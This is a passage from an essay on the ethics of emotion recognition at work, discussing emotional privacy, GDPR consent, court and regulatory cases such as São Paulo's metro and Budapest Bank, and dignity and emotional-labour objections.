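Mainz would reply that the Inference Principle also covers inferences made with a computer, since Tim uses one. But it covers only information obtained legitimately, and he concedes in a footnote that someone who asks for facts, knowing that the other person doesn't realise what those facts reveal, may have obtained them by deception. An employer that installs cameras "for security" and then runs an emotion classifier on the video seems to be in that position. Whether staff who know about the classifier have freely agreed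 to it is a separate problem. So the principle permits fewer workplace systems than it first appears.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a legal right against unreasonable "high-risk inferences", roughly those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. An organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference.

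An employer that scored applicants' faces in video interviews would struggle to explain why a face is acceptable evidence about an applicant and what their mood in an interview has to do with the job. It would also struggle to defend the software's reliability outside posed photographs.

The reliability test would become easier to pass as the software improved. A regulator would then have to decide whether faces are acceptable evidence and whether moods are relevant, and would need something like contextual integrity to do so. The proposal gives people a badly needed way to contest inferences, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with an accurate inference.

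### Emotional privacy and its neighbours

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) introduced the term "emotional privacy" in *Emotion AI at Work*, an interview study with 15 American workers. They define it as privacy over one's emotions and call for an individual right to it. More fully, it is a person's claim to control whether their emotions are inferred, recorded and used, and by whom. The study draws on contextual integrity and other theories, including one by the communication scholar Sandra Petronio. In her theory, people who share private information come to own it jointly with those they tell, and their privacy is violated when someone breaks the rules they expect to govern it.

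An emotion can be private without being kept secret from everyone. A grieving employee who has told her family, her friends and half her team can still object if software reports her grief to the personnel department. Munch and Mainz make a similar point in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* when they explain contextual integrity. Friends who confide in each other lose no privacy, because the norms of friendship allow it.

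European data protection law sets rules for handling information about people, and it mostly applies when the information can identify someone or single them out. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey has observed that data protection law barely addresses an intrusive strip search, whereas the human right to respect for private life would cover it. Emotional privacy is closer to that broader right, because someone can object to a machine examining their feelings whether or not it keeps a record.

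According to Inoshita, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed mental privacy in 2017 as one of four rights in response to technology that can read mental states. It covers thoughts, memories and intentions as well as feelings, and much of the debate about it concerns devices that measure the brain. Emotional privacy is narrower, and it applies however emotions are read, including through an ordinary webcam.

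Freedom of thought protects having a thought or feeling, while emotional privacy protects control over who finds out about it. An employer who secretly learned that an employee was miserable would violate the employee's emotional privacy but not their freedom of thought. Punishing the employee for being miserable would threaten that freedom too. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because people who know that someone is watching may try to change what they feel.

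### From a glance to a year of readings

A perceptive colleague notices that someone has been crying. Contextual integrity and the Inference Principle both permit this, the former because people in offices notice such things. Rumbold and Wilson would say that a colleague who couldn't help noticing has done nothing wrong, but they would object if the colleague knew the person was hiding something and set out to discover it. A definition of emotional privacy that condemned ordinary noticing would be too strict for anyone to live by, so emotional privacy must be a claim to reasonable control, as Marmor argues.

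If the colleague wrote these observations down, with entries like "Tuesday, 10.15, red eyes" and "Wednesday, 14.00, snapped at the printer", most people would find the log disturbing, even if the whole office saw everything in it. The log breaks an unspoken rule that people let each other's bad moments pass. Nozick's idea that innocent steps lead to an innocent result doesn't justify it, because keeping the log is a further step and may not be innocent. Mainz could agree, since the Inference Principle covers inferring but not recording. Software usually keeps a record, so the log is a better starting point for thinking about it than the glance.

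A camera can keep the same log for everyone. Sun's office system took about 14 readings an hour, a rate that would produce about 25,000 readings of each employee over a year of 225 eight-hour days. No colleague could collect that many, and a long record can reveal things that no single reading does. It might show that someone's mood drops after every meeting with one supervisor, or that it changed in March and never recovered.

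Rumbold and Wilson give a similar example with locations. A program called Creepy collected the places where a person had posted tweets and photos and mapped them. One location-tagged photo reveals little, but the map shows clusters around the person's home and workplace.

Inaccuracy offers limited protection, because random errors average out over thousands of readings of one person, as they do over a large group. Software that judges single moments poorly could still detect a change in that person over several months.

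If a camera wrongly labels a contented employee "sad", it isn't obvious that the employee has lost any privacy. The philosopher Lauritz Munch discusses the view that privacy is other people's lack of knowledge about you, and on that view a wrong guess doesn't reduce the employee's privacy. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy, though he notes that theorists who follow the American legal scholar William Prosser might disagree.

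But Munch points out that defining privacy as a lack of knowledge fits poorly with judgements about which acts violate the right to privacy. Someone who opens another person's diary and misreads the handwriting learns nothing true but still does something wrong. If emotional privacy is a claim to control whether anyone infers one's emotions at all, it covers failed attempts too. A wrong label can also reduce an employee's privacy later, because the employee may have to tell a manager what they actually felt in order to correct it. Still, the main harm of a wrong guess is usually the misjudgement, which the reliability test proposed by Wachter and Mittelstadt addresses more directly than a privacy claim does.

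### Systems that identify no one

Developers often say that their systems don't identify anyone. In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) accepted this for the sake of argument and asked what privacy problems would remain. Biometric systems usually measure the body to identify a person, as a fingerprint reader does. "Soft biometrics" sort people by bodily traits that many of them share, and McStay includes emotional expressions among these traits. In McStay's view, information can therefore be intimate without counting as personal data under European law, a gap that depends on how the law defines biometric data.

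McStay also argues that groups can have a stake in privacy, and borrows an image from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the fisherman wants the whole shoal. A company could learn how commuters at one station react to advertisements, and treat them differently from commuters elsewhere, without knowing anyone's name.

McStay then looked at interviews with people in the field. Of 108 conducted between 2015 and 2017, 33 dealt with systems that don't identify anyone: 21 with people in industry, six with privacy groups and six with lawyers and others in regulation. McStay found less antagonism between companies and privacy groups than expected. Both sides wanted people to have control over the technology and to know when it was in use. A representative of Emotiv, which makes brain-sensing headsets, complained that there were no regulations for such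 data. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought emotion tracking was acceptable if it improved people's interactions with machines and they were aware of it. At a workshop in London in 2016, 21 participants from industry, regulation, law and academia agreed that emotion detection should never be covert, even if it identified nobody.

The agreement had a lot to do with self-interest. An interviewee at a global technology firm said that clients were holding back because they feared bad publicity. Advertisers and retailers were the main exception, and few of them were uneasy about reading emotions in public if the data weren't legally personal. McStay called the consensus "weak" because its members had different motives, and he expected it to be temporary. Agreeing also demanded little of the companies, since none asked for extra legislation and it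 is easy to endorse control and transparency in an interview.

McStay's November 2015 survey of 2,068 people in the UK covered five uses of emotion detection, including an outdoor advertisement that scans onlookers' faces and changes if they don't seem to like it. On average, 50.6% rejected the uses outright, 30.7% accepted them if the data were anonymous, and 8.3% accepted them even if the data were linked to their identity. Among people aged 18 to 24, 31.4% rejected them outright. The survey can't show whether the people who rejected the uses outright objected even to anonymous readings or just didn't believe the data would stay anonymous.

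The privacy claim is hardest to defend when a shop display detects a frown and switches to another advertisement without identifying anyone or keeping any image or other data. A salesperson who sees the same frown and brings out a different coat does much the same thing, and few customers would call that an invasion of privacy. One difference is that customers can see the salesperson looking at them, but a clear sign on the display would remove much of that difference. Gus Hosein of Privacy International still objected to anonymous systems, telling McStay that "it is still taking something from me". That complaint is reasonable for a hidden camera, but for a display with a clear sign, the stronger worry is probably how the shop uses the reading.

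### Local processing, averages and deletion

Companies can respond to the privacy objection by processing the video on the device, reporting only group averages, or deleting the data straight away.

With on-device processing, images and readings need not leave the camera, phone or car that captured them. One app developer told McStay that sending emotion data to the cloud would create "an after-market of emotions", and preferred to keep it on the phone. Keeping the data on the device works well if the reading goes only to the device's owner, as in a private mood diary that the owner chose to switch on.

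But local processing does not guarantee privacy. Sun's office system processed its video in the building, which protected staff from outsiders but not from their employer.

Averages hide individuals only if the group is large enough and the manager can't compare one average with another. Suppose a manager sees only the average sadness score for a team of ten, and it is 0.30 on Monday. On Tuesday one person is away and the average is 0.25. If the other nine scores haven't changed, the absent person's score on Monday was

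10 × 0.30 − 9 × 0.25 = 0.75.

In practice, the other scores would change from day to day, so the manager would get only a rough estimate, though repeated absences would improve it. A company can reduce the risk by reporting only on large groups and adding small random errors to the averages.

Even a properly protected average mood score can affect the people in the group. A manager might cut a team's home working because its score fell, including for members whose own mood never changed. IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* makes the same point about a system that links a postcode to a health risk, which could stigmatise residents who have never used the system. No existing law gives a neighbourhood its own right to privacy. Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether analysing large groups without trying to identify individuals can violate anyone's privacy. Such analysis is surely a smaller intrusion than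 keeping a file on each person. But a company that wants to know whether a new shift pattern is making people unhappy could run an anonymous survey, which lets staff decide what to reveal.

Deleted data cannot be leaked or misused later. But a company that deletes the video and keeps the label "distressed" has kept the more sensitive part. Deleting the label too does not reverse any decision the company has already made because of it.

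Deleting every image of an employee also doesn't stop the software from making the same inferences about them tomorrow, because the classifier learned from other people's faces. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* argues that rights to access, correct and delete data miss the problem when a model can generate sensitive inferences that people can't foresee or control. Munch and Mainz argue that the people whose information makes such inferences possible generally do nothing wrong by sharing it, except perhaps in special cases such as an identical twin who publishes a genetic test. If so, the responsibility lies with whoever uses the classifier on the employee.

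## When agreement to be analysed counts as consent

Most of the privacy objections no longer hold if the person has agreed to have their emotions read. Someone who asks an app to track their mood from their face has chosen to share it. Even Rumbold and Wilson accept that people can deliberately waive their right to privacy. Companies therefore have good reason to ask people to sign a form or click to agree. But an employee who signs because refusing might hurt their chances of promotion has not freely consented.

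European law has detailed rules for deciding when agreement counts as consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, and lets people withdraw it later. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains how to apply that definition in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, so an organisation that can't get it may still have another. Even with consent, the board considers it unjustified to collect data that is unnecessary and fundamentally unfair. The GDPR's conditions for consent are also sensible ethical tests in countries where the law doesn't apply.

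### Four people in front of a camera

People whose faces might be analysed include employees in offices with cameras, applicants recording video interviews, shoppers walking past a display, and owners of phones that pick music to suit their mood.

To give informed consent, people need to know at least who is collecting the data, what data, for what purposes, and that they can withdraw consent. The phone's owner can read all this on a setup screen. The applicant knows about the recording but may not know that software will score their face, and an employee who has heard only about "security cameras" doesn't know that either. The shopper has the least chance to find out, because the camera may have analysed their face before they are close enough to read the sign. Error rates aren't on the board's list but probably should be, because someone who thinks the software reliably detects feelings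 has misunderstood what they are agreeing to.

Consent must also be specific, with a separate choice for each purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of a cable company that has consent to use viewing habits to suggest films. If it then wants to let advertisers use them too, it has to ask again. Similarly, someone who agrees to have music matched to their mood hasn't agreed to advertising matched to it. An employee may join a stress programme without agreeing to let a manager bring up the readings in an appraisal. An applicant may agree to have an interview scored for one job but not want the vendor to train its software on it, and a shopper may not mind a camera that counts visitors but object to one that judges their reactions. Regulators usually reject purposes as vague as "marketing purposes" or "future research".

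Consent is free only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without being penalised. In one of the board's examples, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and works only partly once the user withdraws consent. The board counts that as a penalty, so the consent was never valid. It sees no penalty when a fashion retailer's customer stops sharing their preferences and loses personalised discounts but still gets the general ones. So the music app may stop matching songs to moods when its user opts out, but it should still play music.

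A shopper who doesn't want to be analysed can leave, but the European Data Protection Board doesn't let a company argue that consent is freely given because people could use a competitor instead. A commuter may not have an alternative. A job applicant who refuses may be rejected and never learn why.

The phone's owner can easily withdraw consent by switching the feature off. An employee can ask the company to stop, but the manager will still remember a bad month of readings, and an applicant who withdraws after a rejection does not undo it. If the shop display is anonymous, there is less to delete, but nobody can find a particular shopper's reading to delete it, so the shop can offer a real choice only before the reading.

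### Passengers nobody asked

In April 2018, São Paulo's metro introduced platform doors with advertising screens and cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics emotion gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4, had them at seven stations. The cameras counted the people in front of the doors and estimated their gender, age group, emotions, and how long they stayed and paid attention. The software supplier's head told METRO Magazine that the expressions included happiness, surprise, neutrality and dissatisfaction. Nobody told the passengers about this, before or afterwards.

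Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, sued ViaQuatro in August 2018 and asked for at least 100 million reais in collective damages. A court soon ordered the company to turn the cameras off while the case continued. ViaQuatro replied that the doors detected faces without recognising anyone, stored no images and produced only statistics.

In a May 2021 trial judgment under the letterhead of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição found that ViaQuatro hadn't proved its claims about the system. The company had never asked for an expert examination and relied instead on a report from another lawsuit, which three individuals had brought and lost. The expert in that lawsuit had tested identical equipment, not the doors themselves. The judge rejected the report because Idec had played no part in producing it.

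ViaQuatro might have lost even with better evidence, because the judge held that even if the doors recognised nobody, the company had still collected passengers' images for commercial gain without their knowledge or consent. Merely detecting a face seemed to the judge "to already touch the concept of biometric data", which Brazilian law protects as sensitive. The judge ordered ViaQuatro to get passengers' consent before using the cameras again, and to pay 100,000 reais. Idec (2023) reported that an appeal court raised the sum to 500,000 reais in May 2023, and that the company could still appeal.

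A sign on the doors would have ended the secrecy, but passengers would still have had no choice. The public prosecutors, whose opinion the judge adopted, thought the worst abuse was that the survey was compulsory, since passengers had to stand in front of the doors to catch a train. More than a million people used the line every day, so it is hard to see how ViaQuatro could have asked them all, but it could have put a screen to one side for people who wanted to take part. The judge also accepted that cameras for passengers' safety are permissible and necessary. The same image of a face can therefore need consent for one purpose and not for another, much as contextual integrity would suggest.

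Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, tested AI on camera footage at eight stations, including Euston and Waterloo in London, mainly to detect safety problems and crime. The magazine WIRED reported in June 2024 that the trial had also used Amazon's image analysis software to estimate passengers' age, gender and emotions. It drew on documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. According to the documents, the results could help measure passenger satisfaction and increase revenue from advertising and shops.

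WIRED called the passengers "unwitting" in its headline. The head of Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trial, told the magazine that the emotion analysis had stopped during the tests and that nobody had stored images while it was running. That addresses concerns about storage but not consent, because people who accept a camera that looks for someone on the tracks haven't agreed to have their mood estimated. The EDPB calls this gradual widening of use "function creep", and it is especially easy here because the cameras are already installed.

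### Why regulators doubt employees' consent

Employers can ask each employee for consent, but regulators doubt that employees can give it freely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers it "problematic" for employers to rely on the consent of "current or future employees", which includes job applicants. People depend on their employer for income, so they are unlikely to be able to refuse a request, such as to accept cameras at work, without fearing the consequences, even if the employer hasn't threatened anyone. The board's predecessor, WP29, had already concluded that employees, including freelancers, are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent".

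A narrow exception covers cases where neither agreeing nor refusing has any adverse consequences. The board's example is a film crew shooting in part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there for permission and gives anyone who refuses an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends.

Hungary's data protection authority dealt with emotion analysis of customers' and employees' voices, rather than their faces, in its 2022 decision against Budapest Bank. The bank recorded every customer service call, and each night software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the caller's emotional state. The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, so that staff could choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It did not tell customers about the analysis or give them a technical means of objecting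 to it, and it knew this when it planned the system, according to the authority's summary in EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The investigation covered the bank's practice from May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it 250 million forints, about €650,000. The bank had never asked for consent. It claimed another of the six legal grounds, a legitimate interest in keeping customers and working more efficiently, but hadn't properly weighed that interest against the effects on the people concerned.

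The bank also used the results to rate its call handlers' work, as the law firm CMS explains in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The authority called for a separate weighing of interests for the call handlers because their subordinate position made them vulnerable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

It isn't clear when this would allow an employer to analyse its staff's emotions. CMS thought the authority had hinted that only informed consent, freely and actively given, could justify such analysis. If so, employers could hardly ever use it, since staff can rarely give that kind of consent. The call for a separate weighing of interests implies that an employer might sometimes be able to justify the analysis without consent. But DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that the authority thought emotion analysis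 justified only in rare situations, such as some treatment of patients, and that it found the bank's tool poor at predicting emotions. The unequal power between employers and staff later became the main reason for the EU's ban on most emotion recognition at work, which applies even if staff agree.

### Consent in the office with four cameras

The monitored Chinese office, whose readings became the research dataset WELD, is a harder case because the company did ask for consent. Its existing security cameras produced 733,780 readings of 49 people. Staff received a written notice when they were hired and again on the first day of each year. It listed the data collected and its possible uses, gave a data protection contact and mentioned a way to opt out. Staff who took part in the research signed a consent form every year and could later withdraw their consent. Sun reports that signing was never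 a condition of employment and that people who declined suffered no "documented or perceived adverse consequences". The dataset leaves out each new hire's four-week probation, when refusing would be riskiest.

This is much better than what passengers got in São Paulo, and better than many workplace consent forms. But Sun doesn't say how many people declined or how anyone established that they suffered no consequences. The paper describes the 49 both as "consenting team members" and as the employees who appeared in the camera detections, so it is hard to tell whether anybody refused. It is also unclear whether opting out stopped the cameras from analysing a person's face or only kept that person's readings out of the research. The system would have had to recognise the person before it could discard their readings.

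The stated purposes were broad. The notice allowed anonymised academic research as well as internal management, and one analysis used people's first 30 active days of readings to try to predict who would leave the company. The prediction first scored 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but fell to 0.52 when Sun used a method that accounts for how long each person had been there. The predictions were therefore barely better than chance, but somebody who accepted a wellbeing programme might be surprised that their readings were used this way. Outside researchers who want the data must promise not to use it in decisions about hiring, pay or dismissal. Sun describes no such promise from the company about its own readings.

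The review board at Hefei University of Technology exempted the study from full ethics review (the September 2026 manuscript still has a placeholder for the exemption's reference number). It did so because the research added little risk to the monitoring already in place, the released data contained no direct identifiers, and no decision about anyone's job depended on the results. These are reasonable grounds for judging a study of old readings. But the first takes the monitoring for granted, and Sun mentions no independent review of whether the company should have been monitoring its staff's emotions.

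Staff can have their records removed at any time, even after leaving the company, and Sun promises to act within 30 days. But removal from copies that researchers already hold depends on those researchers, who will get a list of the people who have withdrawn.

Sun concedes that the employment relationship "may compromise the voluntariness of consent" and that no ethics review fully resolves the problem. Sun suggests that researchers could instead prompt people several times a day to report how they feel, and ask for consent with each prompt. This would produce far fewer readings, but people could say no on a bad day without leaving the study.

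### A face can't be left blank

An employee who signs the consent form because they feel unable to refuse will find it hard to hide their emotions afterwards. Anyone can skip a question on a questionnaire or write "fine", but a wince or a laugh can start before the person has decided whether to show it. The cameras in Sun's office ran for 12 hours a day, and few people could watch their expression for that long while working. People also forget about cameras, which is one reason researchers like them.

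The classifier in Sun's office scored even blank faces for emotion, giving "angry" an average of 19.4% of its confidence. Individual averages ranged from 10% to 36%, and the highest belonged to people with thick brows or mouths that turn down at the corners, features unrelated to anger. When Sun recalibrated the output using 1,000 frames hand-labelled by trained people, the average fell to 6.1%. The original system would therefore have rated some employees as angry however carefully they hid their feelings.

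Employees have to be able to refuse the analysis before the camera is turned on, because refusing lets them control what the employer learns. If they can only try not to react, they have very little control over it.

### Is a clear opt-in enough?

Defenders of workplace systems can reply that a clear opt-in, with no penalty for refusing, gives people that choice. They have a fair point that unequal power does not by itself invalidate consent, since every employment contract is between unequal parties and few people think all of them are void. An employee may want a tool that warns them when they look stressed, and forbidding it for their own good would be patronising.

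The comparison with contracts is weaker than it looks, though. An employer needs some data to fulfil the employment contract, such as bank details to pay wages, and European law doesn't require consent for that. Consent matters for data the job doesn't require, which employees should be able to refuse to share without consequences for their job.

Promising not to punish refusal doesn't guarantee this, because refusal is informative. Go back to the invented company with 200 employees, of whom 10 are distressed, and suppose it offers an optional mood monitor. Of the distressed employees, 8 decline, because they have the most to hide. Of the other 190, 42 decline on principle or because they can't be bothered. A manager who sees the list of 50 refusers can work out that

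8 / 50 = 16%

of them are distressed, compared with 5% of all staff and about 1% of those who joined. Nobody has broken the promise, but declining has made each of those 50 people look three times as likely to be in trouble. Employees who foresee this may join just to avoid suspicion, which leaves the remaining refusers looking even worse.

Not wanting to appear in the background of a film reveals little about a person, so the film crew doesn't create this problem. If the employer used the same remedy for emotion cameras and moved employees who refused to another part of the office, everyone would see who had refused.

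The GDPR puts the burden of proving consent on the organisation, so an employer has to be able to show that staff can refuse without any disadvantage. It could start by publishing how many people refuse and how many later withdraw. A refusal rate near zero is a bad sign if an anonymous survey finds that many staff would rather not take part. If 40% say so and only 2% refuse, apathy may explain some of the gap, but pressure is the more obvious explanation.

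The employer could also check whether refusers do as well as everyone else in pay, promotion and dismissals. This is worth doing but will rarely be conclusive. Suppose 10% of staff normally get promoted each year and 100 people refuse. If they are treated fairly, about 10 of them would be promoted, give or take 3 by chance, so the company couldn't detect a penalty that cut the number to 7. In a team with only five refusers, there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that none would be promoted even under fair treatment, so a year with no promotions would be little evidence of a penalty.

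Since outcomes are weak evidence, the design of the system matters more. Employees can most plausibly refuse without repercussions if managers can't find out who refused. A company could pay for a mood-tracking app that runs on employees' own phones and shows the readings only to them, with a contract that stops the vendor from telling the company who uses it. An opt-in is enough for a tool like that, but not for ceiling cameras and a manager's dashboard, because the manager can see whose name is missing.

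### Agreement through a union or works council

A union or a works council (a body that staff elect to represent them to management) could negotiate for everyone, and it can do things that an employee alone with a consent form cannot. It can reject a system without exposing any individual, hire someone to test the software, insist that readings never reach managers, and keep checking after the system is running.

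The GDPR lets countries set more specific rules for employees' data by law or by collective agreement. In Germany, works councils have a legal right to a say before an employer introduces technical devices that monitor staff's behaviour or performance. But the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024, in a case about a German company's personnel software, that a works agreement must still meet the GDPR's general requirements and that courts can review whether it does. A works council's agreement therefore can't make an unlawful system lawful.

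The ethical case for limiting collective consent is that emotional privacy belongs to each person, and a majority may be willing to trade it for something else. The people with the most to lose are often a minority, such as employees with depression or autistic employees whose expressions the software misreads. Their representatives may not know about their condition because they have kept it private. A collective agreement works better as an additional safeguard that settles whether the employer may ask for consent and on what terms. Each employee should still be able to refuse without a manager finding out.

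Neither arrangement does much for job applicants. They usually have no vote in the union or works council, and an employer that scores video interviews will notice which ones have no score. The employer could protect applicants by having people assess every interview and keeping emotion scores from whoever makes the decision, but it would then have little reason to buy the software.

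## Dignity, emotional labour and who decides what a person feels

Some critics would object to emotion recognition at work even if the readings were accurate and staff had freely agreed to them. They find it degrading for at least three reasons: scoring people's feelings treats them as objects to be managed, it makes them fake feelings for their employer, and a machine's reading replaces their own account of what they feel.

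### People as things to be managed

The object argument borrows from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. All employers treat staff partly as means, since they hire them to get work done, but they can also treat staff as people who have reasons for their feelings and can explain them. Emotion recognition makes it easy to skip the explanation. A manager who sees a team's mood score drop can adjust the lighting, break times or bonuses until the score recovers, without asking anybody what was wrong. Proponents of the argument object that this treats people like equipment, and that they deserve better.

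In making the case for cameras, Sun lists the drawbacks of older methods: people misremember how they felt when they fill in surveys, get tired of repeated prompts, and have to charge and wear sensors. A camera doesn't need this cooperation. But a survey question gives people a chance to explain themselves or keep quiet. One worker interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues was happy for her employer to ask questions that she could choose to answer, but not to put her "under a microscope".

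Long before they had cameras, employers tried to learn more than staff chose to tell them. According to Roemmich and colleagues, American firms in the 1920s used surveys and interviews to bring out workers' "latent or unconscious sentiments". Personality tests were common by the 1960s, and lie detectors by the late 1970s. A 1988 law banned most private employers from using lie detectors.

A company can treat people as objects when it surveys them, and it can use a camera without doing so. For example, it might learn from mood readings that a team was miserable, and then talk to them about it. The argument that emotion recognition treats people as objects is a good objection to steering people by their scores, but it doesn't rule out collecting the scores.

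Anyone who objects to emotion recognition on grounds of dignity also has to explain why measuring workers' feelings degrades them, when few people think measuring a salesperson's sales does. The most plausible answer is that the employer pays for sales, not feelings.

### The required smile

Some employers pay workers to show particular feelings. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term emotional labour for inducing or suppressing feelings to convey the emotion a job requires. She discussed flight attendants, who had to be warm to passengers, and bill collectors, who had to be harsh to debtors. She distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only what they show, from deep acting, in which they make themselves feel the emotion.

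The display argument builds on this account:

1. An employer may require a display of feeling where the work needs one, as a hotel does at its front desk.
2. That doesn't entitle it to the feeling itself, or to a display when the work doesn't need one.
3. Software that scores emotions all day, with consequences for low scores, pushes workers to supply both.
4. So the employer takes more than it is entitled to.

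Defenders can reply that service jobs have always required warmth, and that a manager who tells staff to smile makes the same demand. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all emotional labour is wrong, but the first premise already accepts some of it. Software changes how closely the employer can enforce the demand. A waiter can drop the smile in the kitchen, or tell the manager that a customer has just been insulting. Software can monitor workers continuously, and it may have no way to take the customer's behaviour into account. A customer service worker told Roemmich and colleagues that when the system monitoring her calls rated her as not perky enough, it prompted her to smile more.

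The best-known case of compelled smiling comes from Canon Information Technology, a Canon subsidiary in China. Newshub's *Canon only allows smiling employees into Chinese office* (2021) reported that the company installed "smile recognition" cameras in late 2020. Staff had to smile to enter the office, and also used the system to book rooms and print.

The headlines make the evidence look stronger than it is. Newshub relied on the Financial Times and Nikkei Asia, and Fox Business' *Canon will only let smiling employees into its Chinese office* also relied on Nikkei Asia, so the two reports don't independently confirm the story. Canon's spokesperson confirmed that the company used the system, but referred to having the smile detection setting "on", which suggests that it could be turned off. Digital Camera World's *Smile for the camera! (Or you can't get into the Canon offices)* adds that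 "smiley face access control" was one of five modules in a product for corporate offices. It is unclear how often the system kept anyone out.

Canon's spokesperson said that people were mostly "too shy to smile" and that, once they got used to it, they kept smiling without the system. Canon presented this as a success, but under the display argument it makes the system more objectionable, because the company was trying to change how its staff behaved even when no camera required them to smile.

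Canon's cameras only detected expressions, so presumably a fake smile opened the door as well as a real one. The company learned nothing private and overruled nobody's account of their feelings, so the objection to letting others decide what a person feels doesn't apply. The system is still open to the objection that employees shouldn't have to display emotions their work doesn't require, since nobody needs to look cheerful to print a document. A perfect smile detector would be just as objectionable, and it might shut out an employee with facial paralysis altogether.

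Employers could use emotion recognition to demand even more than Canon did. Staff can satisfy a smile detector with surface acting, but if software could tell real cheerfulness from fake, they would need deep acting, making themselves feel cheerful, to score well. Such software would also take away the protection some workers get from putting on a calm face to hide their feelings from their employer. Making the software more accurate would therefore strengthen this objection, even though it would weaken the complaint about misreading.

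A teacher interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues said her employer already wanted her to feel certain emotions as well as show them. Software analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, and her employer used the results to coach teachers and warn them that they might not be rehired. The employer told her that the way she felt about her lesson plans was "not how you should be feeling". This is one person's account, but it shows that an employer can demand particular feelings whether or not its software identifies them correctly.

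### Whose word counts

In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, the researcher R. S. Kim recalls a job applicant who received an automated rejection after software gave her a low score for "enthusiasm" in a video interview. She told Kim that she had been nervous, and that in her culture restraint is a sign of respect. She had no way to contest the score. Kim thought privacy didn't quite cover the problem, which was whose interpretation counted. In a 2026 paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, Kim proposed a right to "affective sovereignty", under which people remain the final interpreters of their own emotions.

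The authority argument behind this has three steps:

1. People have an authority over what they feel that observers lack.
2. An organisation that acts on a machine's reading, and won't let the person correct it, overrides that authority.
3. Overriding it wrongs the person, even if the reading happens to be right.

People can misread their own feelings. A man who slams drawers and snaps at everyone may sincerely insist that he isn't angry, even though his colleagues can see that he is, and good software might detect it too. If first-person authority meant that people can't be mistaken about their feelings, this example would refute it.

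Neither Kim nor Inoshita claims that self-reports are infallible. Inoshita follows the philosopher Richard Moran, who in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) treats first-person authority as a matter of taking responsibility for one's own attitudes, not of observing them especially well. The man with the drawers can ask himself whether he has anything to be angry about, and he has to stand by the answer. A friend can help by telling him that he sounds angry, but can't answer the question or stand by the answer for him.

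On this view, software that privately told him he looked angry wouldn't wrong him and might do him some good. His employer would wrong him if it recorded him as angry in his personnel file regardless of what he said. It rarely needs such a record, because it can deal with the slammed drawers without deciding what he felt. In the newsletter profryankim, Kim asks who has the authority to make an inference "decisive", a question that remains even when the inference is accurate.

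Inoshita tries to give the right a stronger basis by deriving it from the point that more labels can't settle what an ambiguous face means. The derivation adds the principle that a system shouldn't have the final say on a quantity it can't recover, just as a scale marked in grams can't settle a difference of half a gram. The person should then have the final say, because they know the most about their own history and circumstances. Wrong labels from outside can also distort how people understand themselves.

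This derivation is weakest where the right is most disputed, as with the man with the drawers. Everyone agrees about him, and Inoshita accepts that a system may have some limited authority in such cases. Observers' disagreement also shows only that they are a poor authority, so the claim that he is a better one has to rest on what he knows about himself. Kim's version does cover him, because it leaves the person as final interpreter however good the predictions become. But Kim treats this as an ethical commitment, which a sceptic need not share.

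Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that ignoring what people say they feel makes the readings worse. In *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022) had 15 workers at a technology company run a face-reading tool for a day and keep a diary of how they felt. The researchers sorted both records into positive, neutral and negative. The tool's dominant emotion matched the diary in 35.4% of 215 comparisons, about the same as random guessing among three options. The tool labelled one worker's yawns as surprise and often labelled another worker, who was short and looked up at the screen, as angry.

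The match rose to 58.6% when Kaur and colleagues looked for spikes in emotion instead, and counted neutral or negative readings as positive while someone was working intensely. They had learned to do this partly by interviewing the workers, so some of the improvement came from asking people what their faces meant. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) reports a similar error, in which a face-reading module labelled people who reported feeling attentive as disgusted in five of eight cases. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that diaries can be wrong too, but few sources are better than a worker who says "I was yawning".

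The philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower, gives another reason to take such corrections seriously. In Fricker's central case, a listener gives a speaker too little credence because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Kim's applicant only partly fits this case, since nobody asked for her account, let alone doubted it, and the employer may simply have trusted the software too much. But if the people who labelled the training data mistook restraint for lack of interest, their prejudice could have affected her score.

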